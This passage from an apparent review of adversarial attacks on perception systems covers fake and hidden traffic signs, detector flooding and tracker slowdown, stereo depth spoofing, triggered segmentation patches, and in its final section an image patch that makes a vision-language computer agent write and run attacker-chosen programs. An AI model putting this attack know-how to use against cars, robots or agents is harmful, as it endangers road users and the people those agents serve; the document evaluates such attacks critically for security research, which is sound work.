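### Old attacks, new scores

Wang, Xie and colleagues rescored earlier attacks with their new measure. For attacks built with full access to the model, measured success fell from about 56% to about 7%. For hiding attacks transferred to other models, the new score was about 13%. These figures come from separate comparisons, so they don't show that transfer makes an attack stronger.

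The new measure also changed which attacks looked difficult. One earlier work proposed both a hiding and an appearing attack, and hiding looked easier under the old measure but much harder under the new one. Some improvements to attack design also had almost no effect under the new measure. One raised the per-frame success rate by over 20% but the system-level rate by only 1%. Such an improvement doesn't help an attacker if the frames it affects don't decide the outcome.

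These new scores come from applying a model of the car's memory to earlier results, not from new drives past the old patches, so they depend on the model's assumptions about correlation. The physical tests on the four cars are better evidence that hiding rarely works in practice, and the new scores help explain why.

### Making a sign appear

A sign-appearing attack makes a car's detector report a sign that isn't there, for example with a poster on a wall or the back of a van. The tester must also check what people see. If the poster plainly looks like a stop sign to passers-by, the detector has simply recognised an imitation of one.

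Including the word "STOP" in a fake stop sign can change an attack's success rate enough to affect a comparison. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested an earlier method that makes fake stop signs with an image generator. It fooled eight detectors in 15.3% of cases on average when the images lacked the word, and in 45.8% when they contained it. In their user study, 68% of participants took the method's images for real traffic signs, so a high success rate for it may be a poor guide to how well an attack meant to escape human notice would work.

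Ma and colleagues' own method, DiffSign, also uses an image generator, but they designed it to make pictures that people will take for a logo or graffiti. They printed the pictures as posters 60 cm wide and filmed them outdoors from up to 30 metres away. They then measured the share of video frames in which the detector reported the intended sign.

| False sign | Sunny | Cloudy | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
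| Stop sign | 85.4% | 74.7% | 47.8% |
| 5 km/h speed limit | 97.7% | 98.8% | 96.6% |

The overall success rate was 83.3%. The researchers argue that a car's memory would raise the night-time stop sign's success rate to 100% at system level. The any-moment rule supports a large increase, since five independent segments at 47.8% would give a 96% chance of at least one success. But if the night-time failures tend to occur together, the increase would be smaller, unless the poster works reliably at some particular distance on every approach.

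The posters also transferred well to other detectors. In a test on a sunny day, with the camera facing the poster, the false stop sign had an average success rate of 90% across seven detectors, including the one used to make it. The lowest rate was 64%, on YOLOv4. SIB's false stop sign transferred much less well. It worked in 98.6% of digital trials on YOLOv3, the detector it was designed for, but in at most 20.4% on any of seven other detectors.

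On commercial cars, Ma and colleagues report a 97% success rate for two models and two types of sign. In a separate evaluation of a whole self-driving system, their false signs caused an unnecessary emergency stop every time, while the earlier attacks never did. The 97% is far above the 6.67% for hiding attacks in the four-car study, as one would expect if a car needs to be fooled only once. But DiffSign is also newer and transfers better than the three older attacks, which could explain part of the gap. To isolate the effect of memory, a tester would have to use hiding and appearing attacks of similar per-frame strength on the same car.

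### Limits of the evidence from cars

Both recent car studies test few models. Testing four cars can show that some commercial system has a weakness, but not what share of cars on the road have it. The 30 combinations aren't independent evidence either, since many involve the same car or the same attack. The simulation study, the four-car study and the work on false signs also share two authors, Ningfei Wang and Alfred Chen, so an independent team has yet to confirm the pattern.

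The four-car study used only transfer attacks, so its 6.67% is a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve against these cars. Morgulis and colleagues tested many designs on a substitute classifier, and an attacker who can do the same on the target car may do better.

Wang, Xie and colleagues inferred how the memory works from the cars' behaviour, because nobody outside the companies can check it. The actual rule may be more complicated than theirs. For example, a car might compare a remembered sign with a map, or give more weight to a detection at close range. Either would weaken the claim that one detection is enough. A software update after the test could also change the behaviour.

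In its announcement of the study, UC Irvine warns of emergency braking, speeding and other violations. The four-car test counted what the cars displayed, so it doesn't establish how often these would happen. The announcement quotes no manufacturer. Wang, Xie and colleagues informed the companies and withheld the names of the cars, adding a fifth model to their published list as a decoy. This protects drivers while a weakness remains unfixed, but owners can't find out whether their car was affected or whether its maker has fixed the problem.

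## Creating false detections and slowing a system down

An attacker who fakes a stop sign needs one believable false detection. An attacker who wants to make a whole vision system useless can hide the real detections among many false ones, or give the system so much work that its answers come too late.

### A patch as the only finding

In *DPatch*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2018) attacked a detector's entire output with a small square in the corner of the image. They had found that Brown and colleagues' toaster patch did not disturb Faster R-CNN, which still recognised every object in their example picture. A conspicuous patch can determine a classifier's single answer, but Faster R-CNN classifies about 20,000 candidate regions separately.

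They therefore optimised the patch as though it were the only object in the scene, using a ground truth that contained a single box at the patch's position, with a label such as "tv". On a standard set of photographs with 20 object classes, a "tv" patch of 20×20 pixels reduced Faster R-CNN's mAP from 75.10 to 0.98, and in the examples shown the detector found only a television in the corner. An untargeted patch reduced mAP to 2.90. The label made a large difference, with a "cow" patch reducing mAP to 0.38 and a "boat" patch only to 33.50.

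Lee and Kolter (2019), in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, found a serious flaw in the attack by Liu and colleagues, who had not restricted the patch to valid pixel values. The patch could therefore be brighter than white or darker than black, which is impossible in a real image. Lee and Kolter repeated the attack on YOLOv3 and compared it with their own patch, which they optimised to make the detector miss the real objects wherever they appeared.

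| Patch | mAP, unrestricted pixel values | mAP, valid pixel values |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4 | 55.4 |
| DPatch | 9.21 | 39.6 |
| Lee and Kolter | 0.25 | 13.8 |

The second column also comes from a harder test, in which Lee and Kolter varied the patch's position, angle, size and brightness. Even so, DPatch lost most of its strength, and they call the restricted version only marginally better than a random image.

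They suspect that DPatch's objective is at fault. Once the detector recognises the patch, the optimisation gains little from suppressing anything else, and the detector often reported the patch with high confidence alongside the real objects. When its pixels are restricted to valid values, DPatch is mostly an appearing attack that adds one false object. Lee and Kolter's patch is a hiding attack that works at a distance, so a sign on the pavement might hide pedestrians far from it.

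They printed their patch on ordinary paper and showed it to YOLOv3 through a webcam. The patch suppressed detections of other objects in view, but it had less effect on distant objects and failed on those the detector was sufficiently confident about. They give examples but no success rate.

Their figures also show how much mAP depends on the confidence threshold. Without any patch, YOLOv3's mAP was 55.4 at a threshold of 0.001 and 40.9 at 0.5. A tester who compared that 40.9 with DPatch's 39.6, measured at the lower threshold, would conclude that the patch had barely lowered mAP.

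### Counting misses and false alarms separately

Because average precision reflects both recall and precision, it can fall when a patch hides objects and when it adds false ones. Two simpler counts keep these effects apart:

false-negative rate (FNR) = missed objects / all real objects

false positives per image (FPPI) = false boxes / number of images

Suppose a detector normally finds every ship in 100 radar images, each containing one ship, and reports nothing else. Patch A hides 50 of the ships. Patch B hides none, but it makes the detector report a false ship in each image with slightly higher confidence than the real one, so the list of boxes ranked by confidence alternates between false and correct detections.

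| | AP | FNR | FPPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Patch A | 50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Patch B | 50 | 0 | 1 |

Under patch A, every remaining box is correct, but recall stops at one half. The detector still finds every ship under patch B, but precision is one half after each correct box. A smuggler would want patch A, because patch B hides no ships. Patch B would suit someone who wants to waste a coastguard's time, since half of its patrol boats would find no ship.

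Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026) report both counts alongside mAP in *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*. They attacked a YOLOv5 detector that finds ships in synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images. SAR combines echoes recorded from a moving platform into a detailed image.

| Patch | mAP | FNR | FPPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.9 | 0.040 | 0.043 |
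| DPatch | 90.4 | 0.065 | 0.052 |
| Lee and Kolter | 92.2 | 0.087 | 0.143 |
| Brown and colleagues | 64.0 | 0.304 | 0.668 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 37.2 | 0.413 | 1.021 |

DPatch lowers mAP slightly more than Lee and Kolter's patch does, but it is weaker by FNR and FPPI, causing fewer missed ships and about a third as many false alarms. The measures can give different results because FNR and FPPI count boxes at one confidence threshold, whereas mAP depends on how all the boxes rank.

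With Zhang and colleagues' own patch, the detector raised about 102 false alarms in the 100 test images, compared with about four without an attack, and missed 41% of the ships. A reader could not tell from the mAP of 37.2 that the patch both hides ships and creates false detections. But some of these errors may be counted twice, because a box that has moved too far from its ship counts as both a miss and a false alarm.

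The comparison between patches is less reliable. Zhang and colleagues used the ships' known positions to size and place their own patch, but placed the others at random. Their patch also darkens the pixels beneath it, whereas a patch usually replaces them. They had no control that darkened the ships by the same amount without an optimised pattern, so it is hard to say how many misses occurred because the ships were fainter. They propose producing the effect with a radar jammer, but tested it only on digital images.

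### How false boxes cost time

False boxes can also slow a detector down before it outputs any results. Non-maximum suppression, the step that removes duplicate boxes, compares candidates with one another, so the number of comparisons can grow with the square of the number of candidates. With 101 candidates there are about 5,000 pairs, and with 19,000 there are about 180 million. *Can't Slow me Down* (2024) models the time this step takes as constant up to a certain number of boxes and quadratic above it.

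Those two candidate counts come from Groundswell, an attack covered in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks that slow AI systems down. Groundswell increased the number of candidates about 188-fold, but the total time per image rose only from 15.2 to 41.4 milliseconds, because graphics processors make many comparisons at once and the rest of the detector takes as long as before.

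The tracker is often a better target because it compares each new detection with every object it is following, including those it has not detected for a few frames. False objects therefore accumulate, and the number of comparisons grows from one frame to the next.

Most published delay attacks do not use patches. *Phantom Sponges* (Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues, 2022) uses one perturbation spread over the whole image, and *Overload* (2023) and SlowTrack, a later attack on trackers, also change the whole image. *TrackFlood* (2026) assumes an attacker who can alter pixels between the camera and the detector, for example through a compromised camera driver. Groundswell suggests using a sticker on the lens or a projection, but was tested only digitally. These results show what an intruder inside the system could do, but provide little evidence about what someone could do with a printed patch.

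*SlowPerception* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the system took 0.03 seconds with or without Daedalus, an attack that its makers had printed. They designed Daedalus mainly to corrupt the detector's output, so this is weak evidence that no printed patch can slow a system down.

### A projector in a car park

Ma and colleagues used a projector costing about $500 to throw changing patterns onto surfaces in two car parks, and filmed the scenes from the viewpoint of a passing car. The patterns produce many small false detections, which make the tracker keep starting new tracks. The attacker needs full knowledge of the detector but only rough knowledge of the tracker. Like a patch, a projected pattern is confined to part of the scene, but it can change from frame to frame.

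Ma and colleagues ran the videos through YOLOv5 and three trackers on three computers. The table gives the results for one car park on the computer with an Nvidia 3090 graphics card. The normal times come from recorded driving scenes, so the added time is approximate. They didn't count lost frames, so the last column is calculated for a camera that takes 20 frames per second.

| Tracker | Normal time per frame | Time under attack | Added time | New frames arriving meanwhile |
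|---|---|---|---|---|
| SORT | 10 ms | 1,325 ms | 1,315 ms | 26 |
| OC-SORT | 10 ms | 882 ms | 872 ms | 17 |
| BoostTrack+ | 63 ms | 4,560 ms | 4,497 ms | 91 |

A system that always moves on to the newest frame would skip all the other frames that had arrived. The delay averaged about 2.5 seconds across all the trackers, computers and scenes. Removing duplicate boxes took only 2 milliseconds of that, no more than normal. Nearly all of the delay came from the tracker, which was following about 1,900 objects on average.

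In digital tests, patterns built on YOLOv5 alone hardly slowed a system that used YOLOv3 or YOLOv4, but patterns built on all three detectors delayed each by several seconds.

Ma and colleagues then put OC-SORT's average delay, about 0.9 seconds, into two driving simulators. At 35 mph, a car travels almost 15 metres in that time, in addition to its braking distance. The simulated car hit a vehicle moving into its lane or ran a stop sign in 97% of 60 runs. These runs tested the effect of a steady delay, but not whether a projector could sustain that delay as a real car drives past. Two of the researchers, Ningfei Wang and Alfred Chen, also worked on the traffic-sign studies, so this evidence does not come from an independent group.

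### Why accuracy can stay the same

An accuracy test normally compares a detector's boxes on stored images with the labelled ones, and a correct box scores the same whether it takes 20 milliseconds or five seconds. On the road, a box that arrives 2.5 seconds late shows where a pedestrian used to be, and a car travelling at 30 mph has moved 33 metres in that time.

Shapira and colleagues preserved the detection of the original objects so that the attack would go unnoticed for longer. False boxes do not necessarily lower average precision either, if they all rank below the correct ones. Counting the objects in the output, which HEART suggests for denial-of-service attacks, can also understate the system's load. In one of Ma and colleagues' digital tests, the tracker followed 2,413 objects on average but output only 3.9, because a new track stays hidden until the detector has confirmed it over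 several frames. A tester who wants to explain a delay should count the candidate boxes and tracks inside the system.

Some delay attacks do ruin accuracy. At its most aggressive, Groundswell left the detector finding only 18% of the objects it had found before. Under a gentler version, the detector still found 64% of them, but it took 24.0 milliseconds per image, within the 30-millisecond limit that Groundswell's makers had adopted. An operator who monitored accuracy would therefore have had a good chance of noticing the aggressive version, which was the one that mattered.

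### Choosing a measure of delay

A large slowdown in one step may make no difference to the whole system. Gu and colleagues' survey gives a simple condition for steps that run one after another. If a step normally takes a share f of the total time T, an attack that slows it by a factor A causes a missed deadline D only if

A > 1 + (D/T − 1)/f

Suppose a system takes 20 milliseconds, spends a tenth of that removing duplicate detections, and has a deadline of 50 milliseconds. An attack that slows only this step must slow it by a factor of more than 16 to make the system miss its deadline. Slowing it tenfold brings the total to 38 milliseconds, which is still in time. SlowTrack slowed the tracker by a factor of 454 on average, but the whole camera system by a factor of 28.

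Frame rate can mislead because it is an average. The next table compares two attacks over 100 frames on a system with the same 50-millisecond deadline.

| | Every frame takes 45 ms | 98 frames take 20 ms, 2 take 1,270 ms |
|---|---|---|
| Frame rate | 22 per second | 22 per second |
| Missed deadlines | 0% | 2% |
| Longest delay | 45 ms | 1,270 ms |

Frame rate is a reasonable measure for a system that indexes recorded video, where only the total time matters. For a car, the share of missed deadlines is the best starting point, because it shows whether the attack has caused a failure. The longest delay is also needed, because a car that misses only 2% of its deadlines may still go more than a second without new information each time. The longest delay observed in testing is only a lower limit on the worst case.

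Whether a missed deadline causes a crash depends on how the car responds. If the car stops safely whenever its perception falls behind, it blocks the road instead, which may be all the attacker wanted.

### Caps and what they cost

The main reason to doubt the more alarming figures is that detectors already limit how many candidates they pass on. The survey describes EVADE, in which Monteuuis and colleagues tested four delay attacks, including Phantom Sponges and Overload. They found that the attacks did not transfer between versions or sizes of YOLO. They also calculated that removing duplicates on a graphics processor would take less than 100 milliseconds, even at the models' candidate limits. On an ordinary processor, YOLOv5's limit of 25,000 candidates allows a delay of two seconds, while YOLOv8's limit of 8,000 keeps the delay below half a second.

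EVADE did not test the tracker, where nearly all of the delay in the car parks arose. Lowering the maximum number of output boxes from 300 to 10 cut the number left under attack from 152–300 to 6–8. This limit applies after the detector removes duplicate boxes, so it does not speed up that step. It does reduce the tracker's work on each frame, but false tracks can still accumulate. With 300 boxes per frame and a tracker that keeps lost objects for 30 frames, the number of false tracks could approach 9,000. Ma and colleagues' attack still caused a delay of at least 1.7 seconds under every limit they tried.

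Newer detectors that need no duplicate removal have the same weakness. According to the survey, *TrackFlood* did not change the speed of such detectors but slowed the tracker that uses their output. No frame missed a 33-millisecond deadline when the attack could change each pixel value by up to 8/255, but at a limit of 32/255, every frame missed it in the worst case.

A cap inside the tracker works better. TrackShield, a defence against SlowTrack, limits how many objects the tracker compares and removes tracks that look false. It reduced missed deadlines from 100% to 0.7%, though it did not restore the tracker's accuracy under attack. Without an attack, its cautious setting lowered the accuracy score by about one point, and its most aggressive setting lowered it from 57 to 15.

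Any cap low enough to stop a flood of false detections may also discard real objects. A limit of 10 boxes suits a quiet road but not a crossing with 30 pedestrians. In one of *TrackFlood*'s tests, the cap that removed almost all of the delay let through only 42% of the detections in clean images. An attacker who knows the limit could also give the false objects higher confidence than the real ones, so that the system keeps its processing speed but discards the pedestrians. *TrackFlood* suggests exempting safety-critical classes from the cap, but an attacker could then make the false objects look like pedestrians.

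## Falsifying distances and regions of a scene

Besides detecting objects, a driving system must estimate how far away things are and which parts of the view are road. It does this with models that output a value for every pixel. A depth estimation model outputs a distance, and a semantic segmentation model outputs a class label such as "road", "building" or "traffic sign". An attacker can use a patch to make the depth model overestimate the distance to a parked car, or to make the segmentation model label a traffic sign as "building".

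### Why an average hides a local attack

Depth models are often scored by mean absolute error, the absolute difference between predicted and true distance averaged over all pixels. Suppose an obstacle 10 metres away fills 2% of an image, and a patch makes the model place it at 20 metres without affecting any other pixel. The mean error rises by 0.02 × 10, or 0.2 metres. The table includes a dirty lens for comparison.

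| | Error on the obstacle | Error on the rest | Mean over the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0 m | 1.5 m | 1.47 m |
| Patch | 10 m | 1.5 m | 1.67 m |
| Dirty lens | 1.8 m | 1.8 m | 1.80 m |

Depth error averaged over the whole image can be higher for a dirty lens than for an attack, even when only the attack doubles the estimated distance to something the car might hit. Pixel accuracy has the same weakness in segmentation. If a model labels a pedestrian who fills 0.5% of the image as road, the score falls by only half a percentage point.

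The remedy is to measure the error on the attacked object alone. The tester has to mark that object before running the attack, because searching the output for the worst region afterwards will turn up large errors even without a patch.

### How stripes confuse a stereo camera

A stereo camera takes two pictures from slightly different positions. Nearby objects shift more between the two pictures than distant ones, and this shift, called the disparity, gives the distance:

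Z = f·B / d

Z is the distance, f is the focal length in pixels, B is the gap between the lenses and d is the disparity in pixels. To find d, the software looks for the part of the right image that best matches each pixel of the left image. Xing, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *DepthVanish*, write this search as

d*(x) = arg min_d C(x, d)

where C(x, d) is the cost of matching pixel x in the left image with pixel x − d in the right, and d* is the disparity with the lowest cost. If a pattern repeats every s pixels, then

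C(x, d) ≈ C(x, d + n·s) for every whole number n

so several disparities fit almost equally well, and noise or a small difference in light may decide between them. Take a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels and lenses 0.3 metres apart, looking at a striped surface 10 metres away. The stripes repeat every 10 pixels.

| Match | Disparity | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Two stripes off | 50 pixels | 6 m |
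| One stripe off | 40 pixels | 7.5 m |
| Correct | 30 pixels | 10 m |
| One stripe off, other direction | 20 pixels | 15 m |
| Two stripes off, other direction | 10 pixels | 30 m |

The errors come in jumps, and they are larger when the surface seems too far away than when it seems too close. Averaging over time can hide them. If the camera gives 7.5 metres in half the frames and 15 metres in the other half, the mean is 11.25 metres, which looks like a modest error even though every frame is badly wrong.

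### The University of Florida study

The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) announced a study of this weakness in September. Sara Rampazzi's team, working with two universities in Japan, tested several sensors, conventional matching algorithms and AI models, and found the same basic vulnerability in all of them. In the driving test, they projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. An autonomous vehicle's perception system then judged part of the patterned vehicle to be closer than it was, an error large enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking.

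The announcement doesn't name the systems or give distance errors, success rates or numbers of trials. Its phrase "enough to trigger" could mean that the car in the test braked, or only that the estimated distance fell below the threshold for braking. The evidence so far therefore supports the claim that different kinds of stereo system share the weakness, but not any estimate of how large the errors are or how often they occur. The team is due to present the study in November 2026 at ACM CCS, a computer security conference.

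Rampazzi stresses that a fence or another regularly spaced object can cause the same error without an attacker. An attacker can therefore exploit a natural weakness, whereas somebody had to optimise the toaster sticker against a neural network. To defend conventional algorithms, the researchers wrote a software change that recognises repeated patterns and keeps the system from choosing a wrong depth. For AI systems, they modified the models instead of training them on more examples of difficult patterns.

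The tester can measure damage as the error in metres whether the stripes belong to a fence or to an attacker, but the relevant rate differs. For an attack, the tester needs the success rate of the most harmful pattern the attacker could choose. For an accidental failure, the tester needs to know how often cars meet such patterns and misjudge them. A car that passes 500 striped objects a day and misjudges 0.1% of them makes an error every two days on average. An attacker who finds out which object caused an error can put up a copy.

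The usual control, an ordinary pattern of the same size, doesn't work here because the attack itself is an ordinary pattern. A better control would be a projection with the same brightness and contrast as the attack but no repetition, because projected light may disturb a camera regardless of its pattern.

### Small patterns that don't work

The Florida researchers say that a small, well-placed pattern can be enough, but in a *DepthVanish* experiment, a patch that simply repeated one texture had almost no effect. The estimated distance was 7.1 metres when the true distance was 7. Earlier attackers had spread repeated noise over the whole image. A small patch leaves more ordinary scenery around it for the model to match, which may be why repetition alone had so little effect.

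Xing and colleagues got much better results by optimising a patch with regular gaps between the repeated textures. The patch worked against two neural stereo models, RAFT-Stereo and STTR, and against Intel RealSense depth cameras. A failed attack with one striped sticker is therefore weak evidence that a stereo system is safe. These findings don't contradict the Florida study, because the models, pattern sizes and positions may all differ.

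In *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation*, Liu, Kuang and colleagues (2025) searched for effective combinations of simple patterns, including repeated blocks, without optimising individual pixels. They measured the effect with D1-all, the share of pixels whose disparity is wrong by more than 3 pixels and by more than 5% of the true value. In low light, their patches kept D1-all above 0.4, while patches with optimised pixels scored close to zero.

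D1-all is a share of pixels, so it depends on which pixels the tester includes. A patch that fills 2% of an image and leaves predictions elsewhere unchanged can raise D1-all over the whole image by at most 0.02, even if every pixel on the patch is wrong. D1-all also counts small and large depth errors equally. With the camera in the example above, a disparity 4 pixels too low turns 5 metres into 5.4 metres and 30 metres into 50, but each counts as one wrong pixel.

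The physical tests in *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* used a small unmanned vehicle that drove up to the patches and stopped 2 metres away, recording about 144 image pairs per test. The vehicle carried no lidar or other depth sensor, so the researchers calculated the reference disparities from images. Any error in that calculation will affect the score, which matters more when the effect is small.

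### Too close or too far

Mean absolute error also does not show whether an object seems too close or too far away, which largely determines how a car reacts. The pattern in Florida made a vehicle seem too close, which may cause needless braking. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) describes the opposite case, a texture covering a vehicle that blends it into the surroundings in the depth map. In tests with Baidu's Apollo software, the car behind kept its speed and lane and ran into the vehicle. A depth test should therefore report the signed error, or give separate rates for objects that seem too close and objects that seem too far away.

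Digital tests of stereo systems need to reproduce a patch's disparity, the difference between its positions in the left and right images, which depends on its distance. In the same work, the texture had little effect when the researchers reused the left view's rendering settings for the right view. Conversely, if a tester pastes a patch onto a car 10 metres away but gives it the disparity of an object 20 metres away, a perfectly working model should answer 20 metres, and the tester would wrongly record a successful attack.

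An attacker can also make a system perceive an obstacle that does not exist. *DoubleStar* (2021) aimed two light beams at a stereo camera. The software matched the glare from one beam in the left image with the glare from the other beam in the right, and calculated a distance from this false match. The false obstacles appeared up to 15 metres away at night and up to 8 metres in daytime. A false obstacle has no true distance to compare with, so the tester has to count false obstacles, as with an appearing attack on a detector.

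In *Evaluation of the effect of optical illusion images on drone collision avoidance*, Kawaoka, Ebine and Mori (2024) tested pictures resembling trick art in simulation and on a commercial stereo camera, and found that they also mislead stereo depth estimation. The evidence that such an error could make a drone hit an obstacle comes only from a simulator.

### A score for the attacker's region

Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SwitchPatch*, propose a score that covers only the part of the image the attacker cares about. Their printed patch never changes, but a visual trigger, such as coloured light on the patch or a traffic cone beside it, switches the model's output. For segmentation they use partial intersection over union (PIoU), which is ordinary IoU restricted to a region S_a chosen by the attacker:

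PIoU = area of (S_t ∩ S_p ∩ S_a) / area of ((S_t ∪ S_p) ∩ S_a)

S_t is the object's true region and S_p is the region the model predicts for it. Suppose the traffic signs in a set of images fill 10,000 pixels in total, and the attacked sign fills 1,000 of them. The model labels every sign correctly except the attacked one, which it labels "building". The IoU for traffic signs is 9,000/10,000, or 0.9, but the PIoU for the attacked sign is zero.

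If the attacker's region lies entirely inside the true object, the denominator is the area of that region, and PIoU is the share of its pixels that still have the correct label. It does not measure which labels the other pixels received. Jiang and colleagues therefore count an attack as successful only if PIoU changes by at least 0.5 and the labels with and without the trigger both match the attacker's plan. A change of 0.5 can still leave half of a sign correctly labelled, which may be enough for a later stage of the system to recognise it.

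Jiang and colleagues tested three segmentation models on two collections of driving scenes, Cityscapes and BDD-100k. The trigger activated the attack, disabled it or changed its goal. The joint success rate, meaning how often the model gave the planned output both with and without the trigger, ranged from 88.2% to 96.1%. When the trigger had to switch between two attack goals, object detectors were much harder to control than segmentation models, with joint success rates of 41.6% to 54.9%. They attribute the difference to the way segmentation models use surrounding pixels to label each pixel.

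The exact figures for segmentation are not fully reliable. Success both with and without the trigger can't be more frequent than success in either condition, but in four of the 18 cases the reported rate is higher, by up to two percentage points. Either the rates come from different images or the results contain mistakes. The discrepancies are too small to change the overall findings.

### Errors under the patch and away from it

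In those driving scenes, the attacked region was the sign that carried the pattern. The results show that the researchers could relabel an object by altering its surface, but they do not show that a patch on a wall could relabel a pedestrian several metres away. During optimisation, Jiang and colleagues gave pixels in the target region a weight of 0.9 and all others 0.2, and PIoU ignores everything outside the region, so neither the attack nor the score was designed to reveal errors far from the sign.

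Errors under the patch should be judged differently from errors elsewhere in the image. The correct label under a patch isn't always clear. If a poster lies on the road, a model that labels it "poster" or "obstacle" is arguably right, but it will be scored as wrong if the dataset still labels those pixels as road. Errors outside the patch are more clearly mistakes, because nobody has altered those pixels. Two patches that each cause 2,000 wrong pixels result in the same pixel accuracy, even if one causes errors only on the patch itself and the other makes the model miss a pedestrian on the far side of the street.

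A tester can report one error rate for the pixels the patch covers and another for the remaining pixels, preferably broken down by distance from the patch.

In depth estimation from a single camera, the known effects of patches are mostly local. Zheng (2024), in *Physical 3D Adversarial Attacks against Monocular Depth Estimation in Autonomous Driving*, observes that flat patches alter only a small part of the depth map, and proposes covering a vehicle's whole surface instead. Jiang and colleagues' tests with real detectors also suggest that a patch's influence fades quickly with distance. With YOLOv5, a traffic cone within 5 centimetres of the patched stop sign activated the attack in 95.5% of cases. At 15 to 20 centimetres the rate was 51.5%, and beyond 30 centimetres the effect was negligible. But a patch can be designed to work at a distance, like Lee and Kolter's, which suppressed detections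 elsewhere in the picture.

### One patch with several goals

Jiang and colleagues tried to make one patch that has no effect in ordinary light, makes an obstacle seem closer under light of one colour, and makes it seem farther away under another. They count an attack as successful if the estimated distance is wrong by at least 14%, or 1.4 metres for an obstacle 10 metres away. Without the coloured light, the estimate must be within 5% of the true distance to count as normal. An error of 10% is therefore neither normal nor a successful attack, although it could still delay a car's braking.

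The table gives simulation results. Jiang and colleagues do not label which of the two depth goals is "closer" and which is "farther" in these results. The joint rate is the share of cases in which every part of the attack succeeds.

| Patch built on | Tested on | Goal 1 | Goal 2 | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monodepth2 | Monodepth2 | 96.7% | 85.4% | 84.8% |
| Depth Anything | Depth Anything | 72.0% | 84.0% | 65.3% |
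| MiDaS | MiDaS | 82.6% | 59.9% | 56.2% |
| Monodepth2 | ManyDepth | 43.5% | 18.7% | 18.5% |
| Monodepth2 | Depth Anything | 12.5% | 6.2% | 0% |

The joint rate depends on whether the attack misses both goals on the same images. In the fourth row, the attack achieved goal 1 on nearly every image where it achieved goal 2, so the joint rate almost equals the lower of the two individual rates. In the last row, it achieved each goal on some images but never both on the same image.

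In physical tests with a stop sign against YOLOv3, the patch behaved normally without coloured light in 84.4% of cases, made the detector mistake the sign for another object in 60.2% and hid it in 98.9%. The joint rate, for success at all three tasks, was only 45.5%. If no two failures had coincided, the failure rates of 15.6%, 39.8% and 1.1% would have totalled 56.5%, leaving a joint rate of 43.5%. The reported rate is close to this, so the failures hardly overlapped.

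By the same calculation, the four rates reported for Faster R-CNN can't all describe the same set of frames. The separate rates are 93.7%, 69.2% and 96.1%, so the joint rate should be at least 59.0% even if the failures never overlapped, but the reported joint rate is 36.7%.

To test depth estimation on a real road, Jiang and colleagues mounted the patch on the back of a parked car and repeated each drive under different lighting. In the nearest distance band, Monodepth2 placed the car too close in 66.7% of frames under one coloured light and too far away in 45.8% under the other. Without coloured light, 87.5% of estimates were normal. Between 9 and 15 metres, the two attack rates fell to 52.5% and 35.4%. Given the separate rates in the nearest band, all three outcomes could have occurred together in anywhere from 0% to 45.8% of cases.

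The reference value for the true distance comes from the car's height in the image, so a 5% error in that height shifts the reference by about 5%, more than a third of the 14% needed for the attack to count as a success. Such an error could move borderline frames across the threshold in either direction.

Which rate to use depends on the attacker's plan. An attacker who wants to make one particular car brake needs only the "closer" goal, so the separate rate for that goal measures their chances. An attacker who also wants the patch to go unnoticed by all other traffic needs normal behaviour in ordinary light as well. The full joint rate applies to an attacker who must be able to choose either effect at any moment. It understates the danger from one who can wait until the effect they want is likely to work.

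## Steering vision-language models and robots

A wrong distance estimate does harm only if another part of the system acts on it. But in computer-using agents and modern robots, one model often both reads the image and chooses the action, so a patch can influence the action directly.

### From pixels to actions

A vision-language model converts an image into lists of numbers, one for each region, and processes them together with the words of a prompt. It then writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A patch changes the numbers for the region it covers, which can affect every token of the answer through attention. If software runs the answer as a command, the attacker can influence what the computer does.

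A vision-language-action model takes a camera image and an instruction such as "pick up the cup" and outputs robot movements. OpenVLA, an open model from 2024, describes each movement of an arm with seven values: three for position, three for rotation and one for opening or closing the gripper. Each position and rotation value is one of 256 options, so making the model output a particular movement is much like making a classifier output a particular label. But the model outputs a new movement after each new camera image, so the robot may recover from a wrong one, much as a car's tracker can keep track of a stop sign when the detector misses it for a few frames.

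### Four conditions for success

Studies of these attacks use the term "attack success rate" for very different results.

| Success condition | What the tester counts | Baseline needed |
|---|---|---|
| Any task failure | Runs in which the system doesn't finish its task | Failures with no patch and with an ordinary patch |
| A chosen movement error | Steps in which the robot moves as the attacker wants | How often it makes that movement anyway |
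| An exact chosen output | Answers that match the attacker's text exactly | Close to zero for a long text |
| A completed harmful action | Runs in which the harm actually happens | How often it happens without a patch |

A robot that drops a cup meets the first condition, even if the attacker wanted it to push the cup towards someone. An agent that writes a harmful command can meet the third condition but fail the fourth because the command doesn't work.

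### A malicious picture on the screen

In *MIP against Agent*, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) attacked an agent that operates a Windows computer from screenshots. A parser marks the buttons and text on the screen, a vision-language model (Llama 3.2 Vision, with 11 billion parameters) writes a short program, and the agent's software runs it. The users' requests came from Windows Agent Arena, a Microsoft test environment, and included everyday tasks such as setting a timer or changing a font.

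The patch was either a 1,000×1,000-pixel square in a desktop background or a 900×900-pixel picture in a social media post. These cover 14% and 12% of a 3,239×2,159-pixel screen. The researchers also changed each pixel value by at most 25/255 so that the picture would still look normal. Most patches in the preceding experiments had no such limit.

They chose two target outputs: a 33-token program meant to fill the computer's memory and a 52-token program that opens a pornographic website. An attack succeeded only if the model wrote the chosen program exactly. They also varied the temperature, which sets how randomly the model picks tokens. At temperature 0, it always picks the most probable token.

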